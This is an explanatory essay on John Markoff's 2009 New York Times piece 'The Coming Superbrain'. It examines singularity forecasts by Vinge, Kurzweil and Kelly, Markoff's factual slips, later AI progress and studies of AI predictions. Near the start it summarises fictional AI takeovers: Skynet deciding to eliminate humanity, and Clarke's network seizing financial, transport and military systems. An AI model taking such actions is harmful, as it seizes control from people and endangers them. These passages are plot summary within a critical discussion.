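# John Markoff's "The Coming Superbrain" (2009) and Silicon Valley's belief in the singularity

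## What the essay said, and the Silicon Valley it described

*The Coming Superbrain* is an essay by John Markoff, then a technology reporter at The New York Times, on whether computers will become more intelligent than people. The Times put it online on 23 May 2009 and printed it the next day on the front page of its Week in Review section. Its subject is the singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than people drive technological change beyond what people can foresee. Some of Silicon Valley's engineers and founders expected to live to see it. Markoff reported on them and on the people who found them ridiculous or frightening. He tentatively agreed (his word was "perhaps") with those who thought his own generation would miss the event.

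By 2009, Markoff, whose degrees were in sociology, had written about computers for most of three decades. He began as a reporter at San Francisco's Pacific News Service in 1977 and wrote a column about personal computers for The San Jose Mercury News from 1983 to 1985, according to the Computer History Museum's *John Markoff*. After three years at The San Francisco Examiner, he joined the Times in March 1988 as its national computer writer and moved to Silicon Valley in 1992, according to a conference biography, TechfestNW's *John Markoff*. His books included *Cyberpunk* (1991), on computer hackers, and *What the Dormouse Said* (2005), on how the 1960s counterculture influenced the personal computer. The essay reads as an account by a local who knew Silicon Valley and its enthusiasms well.

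### What Markoff wrote

The essay, datelined Mountain View, opens with *Terminator Salvation*, which had just been released. The film's villain, Skynet, is a military computer system that becomes aware of itself and decides to get rid of humanity. Markoff traces the idea of a network that becomes conscious by itself to Arthur C. Clarke's short story "Dial F for Frankenstein". Gregory Sullivan's mailing-list post *Re: Singularity* (1997) summarises the story, in which the world's telephone system, with its switches, computers and electronic libraries, reaches "criticality" and acquires "a weird sort of consciousness". On 1 December 1975 every telephone in the world rings. Markoff adds that the new mind behaves like a baby and causes chaos as it takes over financial, transport and military systems.

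Markoff writes that artificial intelligence was back in fashion, with NASA, Google and a new round of start-ups working on search engines, machines that listen and machines that walk. He says this new respectability had revived the old question of whether computer intelligence would surpass our own, and how soon.

The name for that event came from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer. Markoff quotes *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), in which Vinge wrote that humanity was on "the edge of change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". Markoff calls the believers "Singulatarians"; the usual spelling is Singularitarians, people who expect the singularity and usually want to bring it about or steer it. He explains that by AI they mean a machine that is self-aware, superhuman in intelligence, and able to design better computers and robots faster than people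 can. An intelligence well above the best human minds in nearly every field is now generally called a superintelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good named the process of machines designing ever better machines the intelligence explosion. Markoff describes this process but doesn't mention Good, although Vinge's paper quotes him at length.

Markoff next discusses Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which settled at about two years. Markoff calls this a description of the rate of industrial change, not a law of physics. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied the same kind of growth to much more than processing power and predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. He also hoped that uploading, which means copying the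 contents and workings of a mind into a computer, would come soon enough for him to escape death.

Some engineers in the Valley mocked belief in the singularity as a new religion, and the novelist Ken MacLeod called it "the Rapture of the nerds". Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, remarked that people who predict utopia always seem to predict it for their own lifetimes. Kelly had a prediction too, though he did not know when it would come true. He was writing a book, *The Technium*, about a global brain, the idea that the world's linked computers, with or without their users, could come to act as one intelligence.

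The essay then describes people who feared the outcome. William Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, thought a catastrophe was more likely than a takeover by machines. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, expected a world war over whether to build such machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a small research group, proposed building "friendly" AI, meaning advanced machines whose goals are reliably good for people.

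Markoff then tells readers that they can probably relax, because AI had advanced unevenly. In 1964 Stanford researchers told the Pentagon that a thinking machine would take about ten years. Twenty years later, a number of AI companies collapsed in an "AI winter", a period when funding and firms disappear after promises go unmet. Markoff quotes the forecaster Paul Saffo, who warns, "never mistake a clear view for a short distance". He ends with the roboticist Gary Bradski, who says that "life's not fair" and that "Kurzweil will probably die, along with the rest of us", shortly before the "great dawn".

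### The film, the school and the summits

Kurzweil was unusually visible that spring. *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about him, premiered at the Tribeca Film Festival in April, and his own film about the singularity was due later in the year. Markoff calls him "a one-man marketing machine". Markoff also mentions a new school, Singularity University, which was to open in June with Google's support.

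Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur behind the X Prize, had announced the school at a TED conference earlier in 2009. It occupied part of the research park at NASA's Ames centre, next to Mountain View, and its first students arrived that summer, as Scientific American noted. Its main offering was a summer programme of about ten weeks on applying fast-growing technologies to large social problems. A year later the Times reporter Ashlee Vance visited for a longer article, *Merely Human?* (2010). Vance reported that Google's co-founder Larry Page had helped set up the school in 2008, that Google had given it more than $250,000, and that some of Google's earliest employees had each put in $100,000 of their own. Vance watched about 40 people take a nine-day course that cost $15,000. Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, mingled with them through a screen on a wheeled robot.

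The school became a for-profit company in 2013, and Google ended a grant that had reached $1.5 million a year. In 2018 a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation reported allegations of harassment and discrimination there. The company left the NASA site for Santa Clara in 2019. It still sells executive courses and conferences, and it has never been an accredited university.

Markoff presents work at NASA and Google as a sign of AI's new respectability, but NASA also leased space to Kurzweil's school and Google helped fund it. He mentions Google's funding but not that the school was on NASA property. These ties prove little, since leasing space in a research park is not an endorsement and Google had clear commercial reasons to work on AI. They do mean that interest in useful AI and belief in the singularity were harder to tell apart in Mountain View than Markoff suggests.

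Believers and engineers also mixed at the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started at Stanford in 2006. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, and Peter Norvig of Google spoke in 2007, and Justin Rattner of Intel in 2008. Saffo, whom Markoff uses as a voice of caution, was also on the 2007 programme. Markoff does not mention the summits, and his essay gives the impression that believers and engineers were separate camps, although they had a good deal of contact.

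### How the essay is built

The title and opening suggest that the essay will be about networks. Skynet and Clarke's telephone exchange become intelligent simply by being connected, without anyone intending it. Markoff drops this idea after the second paragraph. When he turns to Vinge, Moore's Law and Kurzweil, he describes machines that people build on purpose and that then build their successors. Networks return only in one short paragraph, on Kelly's global brain.

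Markoff offers no evidence that linked computers could wake up. He suggests no mechanism, describes no sign by which anyone would recognise the event, and names no researcher who studies it. He relies on a short story from the 1960s and a book that its author had not finished. The Vinge paper he quotes would have been a better source. It lists several routes to superhuman intelligence, one of which is that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Sullivan had connected that passage with Clarke's story in 1997. Making the same connection would have let Markoff develop his opening. Without it, readers may easily take the waking network and the self-improving machine for the same prediction, although either could happen without the other.

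Self-awareness is a similar source of confusion. Skynet and Clarke's network are both conscious, and Markoff writes that the Singularitarians have self-aware machines in mind. Vinge does speak of computers that are "awake". But Good's argument needs only a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task, including designing machines, whether or not it is conscious.

The essay relies mostly on quotation, and its choice of speakers is odd. Kurzweil's forecast is the main target, but Markoff never quotes him directly, only a line from his school's mission statement. The named doubters include a novelist, a magazine editor and a professional forecaster. Markoff mentions "hard-nosed technologists", some of whom call the whole idea a religion, but he neither names them nor gives their arguments. The one technical sceptic he quotes by name is Bradski, who builds robots, and his line is a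 joke about timing that, taken literally, concedes that the great dawn is coming.

Markoff could have found named critics who gave reasons. Five weeks before the essay, two neuroscientists, Aamodt and Wang (2009), had argued in *Computers vs. Brains* that Kurzweil's book neglects key differences between brains and computers. The engineering society IEEE had published a special report on the singularity, with signed articles by Brooks, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, and others. And in February 2009 a panel of AI researchers had met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to discuss the long-term future of their field. The essay mentions none of this, so its readers learn what people in the Valley felt about the singularity but very little about why an expert might think it near, far or impossible. That may be reasonable for a short newspaper piece, but it makes the essay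 better evidence of the Valley's mood than of anything about machines.

### Errors of fact

Markoff dates "Dial F for Frankenstein" to 1961. Two entries in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, *Computers* and *Playboy*, place it in Playboy magazine for January 1964, and Sullivan's post gives 1965. The 1964 date is preferable because the Encyclopedia identifies the issue by month. History of Information's *Arthur C. Clarke Publishes "Dial F for Frankenstein"* also gives 1961 and quotes Markoff's description of the story. It very probably took the date from Markoff, since its compiler consulted another source for the page on 24 May 2009, the day the essay appeared in print. Both that page and the Encyclopedia report that the story helped inspire Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, but the essay does not mention this.

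Markoff makes a more consequential slip when he writes that the concept of ultrasmart computers "was dubbed" the singularity in Vinge's 1993 paper. Vinge had used the word in print ten years earlier, in the January 1983 issue of Omni magazine. In that piece, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces in *Singularity*, he foresees intelligences greater than our own and compares the change to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, on his website, Vinge calls the Omni article "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". He later recalled using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. So the prediction was about 26 years old when Markoff wrote, not 16, which matters because his conclusion depends on how long people have been promising thinking machines.

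The word is older still in a looser sense. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann, who died in 1957, about how technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge quotes the remark in 1993 and separates it from his own idea. He thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, only faster, whereas "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Markoff's summary is closer to von Neumann's version, because it says Vinge argued that accelerating progress had brought the world to the edge of change. Vinge thought the cause would be the creation of minds greater than ours, and that runaway progress would follow from it.

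Markoff also writes that "the Stanford University computer scientist John McCarthy" coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956. McCarthy was then at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, which hosted the summer conference that founded the field, and he did not join Stanford until the 1960s. "Stanford" could refer to his later career, but in an essay about Silicon Valley it gives the impression that AI began there.

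### Reception

The surviving responses are few and mild. *AI Primer from the New York Times* (2009), a blog post published the day the essay went online, called it "not a very inspired article" but said it outlined some basic history. The blogger expected the convergence of human and machine abilities to flourish "within a decade, perhaps less". The first commenter replied that satellite navigation systems had sent motorists across bridges that did not exist. The biologist Deric Bownds, in *The coming superbrain?* (2009), found the essay "timely" and had little doubt that people would eventually build machines aware of their own internal states.

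Mike Palij of New York University recommended Markoff's essay to a mailing list as an attempt at balance between hopes and fears. For a fuller treatment, he suggested *Artificial Dreams*, a book in which Hamid Ekbia is sceptical of Kurzweil on several points. The Times returned to the subject in June 2010, giving Vance's article two pages of its Sunday business section. Vance's article, not Markoff's, prompted Reason magazine's headline *The Singularity Goes Mainstream*.

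## Predictions drawn from linked computers and faster chips

Markoff reports two reasons for expecting superhuman machines. One is that the world's computers are increasingly connected and might begin to act as a mind. The other is that computers get faster at a steady rate, so people can estimate when they will match a brain. Vinge, Kelly and Kurzweil had all published fuller versions of these arguments.

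### Minds made from networks

The network route that Vinge proposed in 1993 relies on its users. Clarke's telephone exchange has to think with its own machinery alone, but Vinge's network already includes millions of people, and the computers help them combine what they know. He classed this as "intelligence amplification", making people smarter by means of machines. He thought it was very likely easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already done the hardest work. In *The Singularity*, a longer version of the same paper, Vinge (1993) added that the Internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". As modest evidence, he cited system administrators who kept complicated computers running by pooling advice on Usenet, an early set of discussion groups. He called this a "group mind".

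Kelly made his case in an October 2008 essay, *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*. A superorganism is a whole, such as an ant colony, whose parts live fairly independently. Kelly treated all the computing devices online as a single superorganism, which he named the One Machine, and proposed that it would pass through four stages: manufactured, autonomous, smart and finally conscious. He suspected that it had passed the first two and was entering the third. Markoff makes Kelly sound more tentative than he was by reporting that the planet's computers "might someday" act together.

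Kelly wanted a claim that evidence could refute, and he looked for evidence to test it. Internet traffic had shifted from the random pattern of telephone calls to one with bursts of every size. He took this as a possible sign of self-regulation, though he admitted that researchers disagreed about it. He also cited a 2002 study of some 300 million packets, the small parcels in which data travels. About 5% of the malformed packets had no known origin, and Kelly said one might be a signal the network had created by itself. This is very weak evidence, since any large system produces errors that nobody has traced. He cited Google as evidence of smartness because its software had learned to spell from its users' behavior. He predicted that the One Machine would learn more languages, answer more questions and process more money. All of this happened, but the same results would be expected if Google's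 engineers were simply improving Google.

The standard objection is that connections are not enough. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, the Australian writer Damien Broderick (2001) wrote that the world telephone network will never "wake up" on reaching some critical density, although AI programs on very fast machines might. He gave no reason, but an obvious one is that a connection carries signals without giving a system a goal, a way to change itself after a failure, or an arrangement of parts that turns signals into decisions. A telephone exchange is organised, but engineers chose that organisation to complete calls.

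Koch and Tononi made a related point about consciousness in the IEEE's special report, Zorpette and Horgan's *The Singularity* (2008). A camera sensor with a million pixels can register an enormous number of patterns, but each pixel works alone, so together they are no smarter than one. On Koch and Tononi's theory, which other researchers dispute, the parts of a conscious system must affect one another so thoroughly that nobody could divide the system without loss. The Internet's parts do exchange signals, but engineers designed them to keep working when others fail. In the same report, Brooks recalled asking Norvig in 2007 whether Google had noticed any unexpected behaviour emerging in its network, probably the biggest in the world. Norvig, who was in a position to know, said it had not, though one company's answer doesn't settle much.

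These objections seriously weaken Clarke's version but affect Vinge's much less, because Vinge's users bring their own goals and do their own learning. Vinge's version is hard to test, though. He conceded in the IEEE report that if humanity and its networks together became a superhuman being, people could still argue about whether the singularity had happened. The "waking" may also just be a new name for people making good use of a tool.

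### From Moore's Law to 2045

The second argument starts with Moore's Law. Moore first put the doubling time at one year, then revised it to two years a decade later. Others soon worked out that the speed of the fastest chips should double about every 18 months, as Adam Becker recounts in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever* (2025).

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) used a different measure, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, and plotted it for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Before 1950 the number doubled every three years. By the 1960s it doubled every two years, and by 2001 about every year. The trend had held through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors before integrated circuits existed, so he expected it to outlast integrated circuits too. He wrote that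 Moore's Law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over.

Kurzweil explained the trend with what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next. In its simplest form, his mathematical model assumes that computing power, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. This gives dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant, so both W and V grow exponentially. Kurzweil then let spending on computers grow exponentially as well, which makes the rate of exponential growth itself increase.

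The algebra is correct, but the second assumption is doubtful. It requires each unit of computing to keep yielding the same amount of new knowledge, however much people have already discovered. Becker cites economists at Stanford and MIT who found that the research effort behind Moore's Law had to rise 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 to keep the doubling time steady.

Kurzweil also claimed that the whole history of life and technology has been accelerating, based on a chart of milestones that crowd together towards the present. Becker thinks this is mostly an effect of perspective, because people remember recent events in detail and only a few salient ones from the distant past. He notes that the list leaves out gunpowder, Newton's physics, the germ theory of disease and the railway, none of which fits the pattern. Kurzweil's case would be stronger without the chart, which is much weaker evidence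 than the record of computer prices.

Kurzweil's dates come from comparing the price trend in computing with the brain's estimated capacity. In *A singularity q + a* (2005), he estimated that about 10^16 calculations per second would match the function of all the brain's regions, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2020. He expected both hardware and software to reach human level by the end of the 2020s. His usual date for human-level AI is 2029, when he expects a machine to pass a valid Turing test, which checks whether judges can tell a machine from a person in conversation. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him calling this "the consistent date I've predicted". He places the singularity in 2045, when he expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

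How much growth lay between Markoff's essay and 2045 depends heavily on the doubling time:

| What doubles | Doubling time | Doublings, 2009 to 2045 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip (Moore) | 2 years | 18 | about 262,000 times |
| Speed of the fastest chips | 18 months | 24 | about 17 million times |
| Computing per dollar (Kurzweil) | 1 year | 36 | about 69 billion times |

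Markoff writes that Kurzweil took Moore's idea "one step further". He does not mention that this step included halving the doubling time, which makes the projected growth 262,000 times greater by 2045.

Vinge relied on the same hardware trend, without a formula, when he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He acknowledged how little anyone knew about the brain's computing power. He reported that at a workshop in 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while another minority thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the first gap would close in 2007, after 10 doublings, and the second in about 2042, after 33. Kurzweil maintained that even large errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move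 his dates by relatively few years, but that is true only if computing power doubles very quickly.

Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates are closer than they look. Vinge was dating the first superhuman intelligence, and Kurzweil's date for a human-level machine, 2029, falls just inside Vinge's window. Kurzweil wrote that a computer that reaches human level "will necessarily soar past it", yet he put the singularity in 2045. The research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, finds it unclear why the disruptive event should come when hardware is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, and not in the early 2030s. Penguin's description of a later Kurzweil book keeps 2045 but changes the multiple, with people enhancing their intelligence "a millionfold". This suggests that 2045 depends less on the calculation than it appears to.

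### The step from computing power to intelligence

Even if the hardware forecast were exactly right, it would not show that anyone could make the hardware think. Kurzweil agreed that capacity was "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and his model includes computing, knowledge of how to build computers, and money, but not intelligence. To fill the gap, he argued in 2005 that brain scanning was also improving exponentially, so by the mid-2020s scientists would have effective models of the whole brain and could borrow its methods. This argument is much weaker than the one about prices, since scientists could have a sharper picture of the brain's wiring without knowing how the brain works. Vinge was more careful, expecting the software to take many false starts and self-aware machines to come only once hardware was well beyond the brain's.

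Aamodt and Wang criticised the same step in April 2009. They estimated that a brain holds about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, if each connection between neurons holds one byte, and they accepted that a computer the size of a brain might hold as much by 2025 to 2030. Their first objection was that the memory alone would use nearly a gigawatt of electricity, as much as Washington, D.C., while a brain runs on about 12 watts. But the gigawatt figure assumes that the power used by chips would keep rising as it had since 1985, so it is an extrapolation of the kind they were criticising.

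Their other objection, which has held up better, was that extra capacity does not make a machine work the way a brain does. Brains guess, settle for answers that are good enough, use emotion to weigh possibilities, and apply a great deal of background knowledge to simple tasks. They pointed out that the most advanced computers had trouble telling a dog from a cat, which a toddler can do at a glance. That changed within a few years, when researchers trained programs on very large collections of labelled pictures, but nobody could have predicted the year from a graph of chip speeds. Aamodt and Wang were right that such a graph leaves out how a machine works, but the gap was easier to close than they implied.

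### What drove AI after 2009

Whether Moore's Law has ended depends on whether it refers to the cost of transistors or their number. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer at Berkeley and a director of Intel, told Becker that the cost per transistor has gone up in the most recent generations of chips. The number of transistors in the most advanced packages still doubles every two years or so, and she expects this to continue through the end of the decade because manufacturers now stack transistors vertically. The smallest transistors are already close to the width of a few atoms, so they can't get much smaller. Kurzweil foresaw both this limit and the move to stacking, though Liu does not expect stacking to keep up exponential growth in density.

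AI advanced anyway, because companies bought many more chips and researchers found ways to get more out of each calculation. The central method was to train large neural networks on text. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the two stages of training that Anthropic and its competitors use. In the first, pretraining, a model learns from a vast body of text, and researchers track its progress by how well it can compress the information in that text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Much of the pretraining text comes from the web, so the Internet's largest contribution to machine intelligence has been to supply human writing for models to learn from, which it did without becoming self-aware.

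Kelly and Kurzweil both came close to seeing this. In a January 2009 passage reproduced in *A new kind of mind* (2009), Kelly wrote that a billion people were training an intelligence by making and clicking links, "instead of dozens of geniuses trying to program an AI in a university lab". He was right about the source of the training, but he expected the web itself to become the mind, whereas the systems that learned from it are separate programs built by a few companies. Kurzweil had come closer in 2001. He expected computers to read on their own by the 2010s, after which people could have them read all the world's literature and send them onto the web to read more. Although reading turned out to be the approach that worked, he thought copying the brain was the more compelling route.

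Better methods now account for much of the progress that people in 2009 expected from chips. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which a model's expected score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. The best models improved by a steady 0.55 units a year. To give the unit meaning, they compared it with the length of task an AI system can complete, measured in human working time, which was doubling about every four or five months. They also estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a given level of ability needs a sixth as much computing a year later. Over two years that is a factor of 36, compared with a factor of two from Moore's Law. They acknowledge that reducing many different abilities to one number is a simplification,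 but the difference is too large for that to explain.

The steady line did not last, either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks back over four years and finds that the best score on a later version of this scale began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. The timing fits a change of method, and a matching jump in chip speed would be hard to find.

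Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do, though he still considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. An Anthropic employee clarified that this total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. At Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second, a brain would need about 300 years to perform 10^26 operations. The comparison is crude, but it shows a gap in Kurzweil's method, since he based his dates on the speed needed to run a mind and left out the work of training one.

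### Networks of AI agents

The idea that a mind could be made from a network has returned, this time with AI agents in place of linked computers. An AI agent is a program built on a trained model that can pursue a task over many steps, and developers now link agents in large numbers. Some researchers think such a group could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as roughly the full range of human mental abilities, before any single system does.

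Some later work draws explicitly on Kelly. *Holos* (2026), which presents a system for connecting agents across the web, opens with a quotation from him about the combined intelligence of all humans and all machines. The paper offers experiments and case studies as evidence of collective intelligence on that scale, and proposes the design as a route to AGI. Showing that many agents can work together is much easier than showing that they form a general intelligence, and the second claim is still only a proposal.

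*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) gives a clearer account of how linked machines might become generally intelligent. Agents already differ in their skills, partly because developers give them different tools and control programs. If agents can hand work to one another, the network may be able to do things that none of its members can, a possibility the paper calls "patchwork AGI". This depends on cost and on shared protocols that let agents from different makers communicate. If replacing human labour with agents stays expensive, agents will have few links to one another and any general intelligence will come later. These conditions make the idea much easier to check than Kelly's One Machine, which had none of this kind.

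These researchers do not rely on connection alone, either. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) accepts that "just having diverse AI agents isn't enough" and looks to the way scientists work for ways to organise them. In one arrangement, a lead agent divides a large goal into parts and assigns them to specialists in coding, reading or data analysis. This answers the objection to Clarke's telephone exchange fairly well, because people supply the goal, the agents gain their skills through training, and someone has designed the division of labour. It also brings the idea back towards Vinge's network, which had intelligent members from the start, though software now fills many of the roles he gave to people.

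Adding more agents may not help much if they are all alike. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how human-level systems might lead to superintelligence, suggests that a group's intelligence could grow with the number of agents and how much they interact, given enough computing power. But it leaves open how much copies of the same language model, given different instructions, would gain from working together.

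## Doubts drawn from missed deadlines and believers' motives

Markoff gives readers two reasons to discount the believers. The first is that AI researchers had promised thinking machines before and missed their deadlines. The second concerns why anyone would want the singularity to be near. Even if both reasons are sound, the arguments based on networks and chips could still be right, because neither reason is about how machines work.

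### The Stanford promise

In *The Coming Superbrain*, the promise of a thinking machine within about a decade dates from 1964, when McCarthy established the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Markoff cites no document. But in *When Is the Singularity?*, Markoff (2016) attributes the promise to McCarthy himself and dates it only to the early 1960s.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who took his doctorate at Stanford, was closer to McCarthy. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, quotes his 1988 book in a review of early AI forecasts. According to Moravec, McCarthy set up the project in 1963, and its "then-plausible goal" was a fully intelligent machine within ten years. This supports the substance of Markoff's story, and Moravec took uploading seriously, so he was unlikely to be trying to embarrass the field. But he was writing 25 years later, and he describes a goal, which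 is not quite the same as a forecast given to a funder.

McCarthy's funding requests were more sober, at least by the end of the 1960s. In *Proposal for Continuation of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project* (1969), McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues asked the Pentagon's research agency for $1,975,859 to cover eighteen months. The main objectives in the proposal's abstract are areas of research, such as representation theory and the mathematical theory of computation. The decade promise is probably genuine, but its exact wording, its year and who made it are uncertain.

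The Open Philanthropy review concludes that some of the earliest AI researchers, but not all, thought human-level machines might be only a couple of decades away. Press reports could be even more optimistic. In a 2016 article, Markoff recalls that in 1958 the Times reported a Navy plan to build a "thinking machine" based on the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's work on neural networks. The Navy expected the project to take about a year and cost about $100,000.

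The companies that collapsed in the 1980s had mostly sold expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. At one trade exhibition, a firm announced in its brochure that it had built a better brain. McCarthy, who had made the most famous broken promise in AI, sat nearby looking unimpressed, and was apparently a sceptic by then.

This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a confident date, but a much weaker reason to think the event is far away, because a missed deadline shows only that the deadline was too early. Rosenblatt's 1958 forecast, for example, was wrong by more than half a century, but neural networks turned out to be the right approach, and today's leading systems descend from them.

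### What Saffo meant

Markoff writes that AI's reversals led Saffo to say "never mistake a clear view for a short distance", but Saffo was using the line as a general rule of forecasting well before the essay. McGee's Musings' *Paul Saffo on rules for forecasting* (2005), a blogger's notes on a conference talk, opens with it. *Embracing Uncertainty* (Saffo 2008), a talk in San Francisco, gives the fullest context for the line. Saffo argued there that new technologies follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. People expect a straight line, so they overestimate change in the short term and underestimate it in the long term.

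Markoff uses only the first half of that rule. The second half is that forecasters should expect surprises once a technology passes its tipping point, and the blogger thought failing to do so was a less familiar mistake but an equally likely one. Saffo also advised people looking for an easy win to find a field that had been failing for 20 years and build on it, since new technologies take about that long to become an "overnight success". Markoff dated the start of AI's troubles to 25 years before the essay, so by Saffo's own rules the AI winter was a reason to start paying attention.

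Saffo described two races for driverless cars in the Mojave Desert. In 2004 only four cars got off the starting line, and none finished. A year later all 23 started and five finished, which he took for an inflection point. He was more hopeful about machines than Markoff's readers would have guessed, although his rules don't provide a way to determine where on the curve a technology currently sits.

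### The Rapture and the wish to live forever

Markoff credits Ken MacLeod with the joke that the singularity is "the Rapture of the nerds", a reference to some Christians' belief that God will take believers up to heaven before the world's final troubles. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces a different wording, "the Rapture for nerds", to a character in MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). The character is mocking a rival faction, so the line is not simply MacLeod's own opinion. MacLeod may not have coined the phrase. Charles Stross, who had just published a novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds* with Cory Doctorow, said in an online discussion, *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), that MacLeod had picked it up elsewhere, though Stross could not remember where.

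Markoff leaves out the documented history behind Kelly's remark that utopians always expect utopia before they die. Two years earlier, in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, Kelly had turned the idea into a law named after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In a 1993 talk in Austria, Maes took everyone she could find who had publicly predicted uploading and compared each predicted date with the year the person would turn 70. According to her colleague Brooks, the years matched in every case.

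Maes kept no data, so nobody can check this. Kelly made his own chart of singularity predictions and found that, even assuming a generous lifespan of 100 years, only about half the predictors expected the event within their lifetimes, far from "always". As an alternative to wishful thinking, he suggested that people find it hard to picture a world they won't be in, so they tend to describe futures within their own lives. He also admitted that he hoped to live to see the singularity himself.

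If Kurzweil believes the singularity will arrive in 2045 because he is afraid of dying, that would explain his belief without showing it to be false. A patient's hope that a drug will work doesn't change the results of the trial. Motives matter most when people have to take a forecaster's word for something. Kurzweil has published his reasoning, so people can examine it. The weak step is from computing power to intelligence, and it would be just as weak if he were indifferent to death.

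AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that wishful thinking would make forecasts unreliable, because people's wishes are unrelated to when AI will arrive. If wishes drove most predictions, readers should ignore those predictions, but they shouldn't conclude from this that AI is a long way off. Doubters can also have motives, such as wanting to look level-headed or not wanting to worry.

### Testing the lifetime claim

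Armstrong and Sotala (2012) carried out the first careful test in *How We're Predicting AI*. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's employer, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range. In 55 cases, he and Sotala could also estimate when the predictor was likely to die, and they measured the gap between that date and the predicted one.

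If people predict that AI will arrive at the very end of their own lives, these gaps should cluster around zero. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death in either direction. If the gaps were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after death, about one in six would fall in that range, so any clustering is slight.

This is fairly strong evidence against the pattern Maes reported, but Kelly's remark to Markoff was looser. A 30-year-old who expects AI in 20 years fits Kelly's remark but misses the five-year window by decades. Armstrong and Sotala did not report how many of the 55 expected to live to see AI, the figure needed to test Kelly's remark.

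A later reanalysis has the same limitation. For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, then added a few predictions, for a total of 65. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, the young would predict longer waits than the old. The correlation between age and predicted wait was -0.017, which is close to zero. AI Impacts concludes that the law probably fails for human-level AI. It may still hold for uploading or the singularity, which were the subjects of Maes's and Kelly's informal surveys and would do more to save a person from death.

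What Kelly noticed may come from a simpler habit of predicting AI in about 20 years. Of the 95 dated predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. Most people of working age can expect to live another 25 years, so anyone with this habit will usually predict AI within their own lifetime, whether or not they fear death. Armstrong and Sotala mention a less flattering motive for choosing such a date: it makes a researcher's work sound relevant while delaying the day when anyone can prove the researcher wrong.

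Armstrong and Sotala's widely repeated finding that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions rested on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how people justified their predictions, not whether they were experts, so Kurzweil, Brooks and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. The lifetime test did not depend on that column.

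When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictor's field, the groups looked different:

| Group | Expect AI in 10 to 25 years (Grace) | Expect AI in over 75 years (Grace) | Median date, predictions since 2000 (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

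The table's samples are small, with only six futurists and six "others" among the predictions since 2000. The people most invested in the idea do give the nearest dates, which fits the argument from motives. But people also choose to work on AGI because they already think it is achievable, and the table cannot separate the two explanations.

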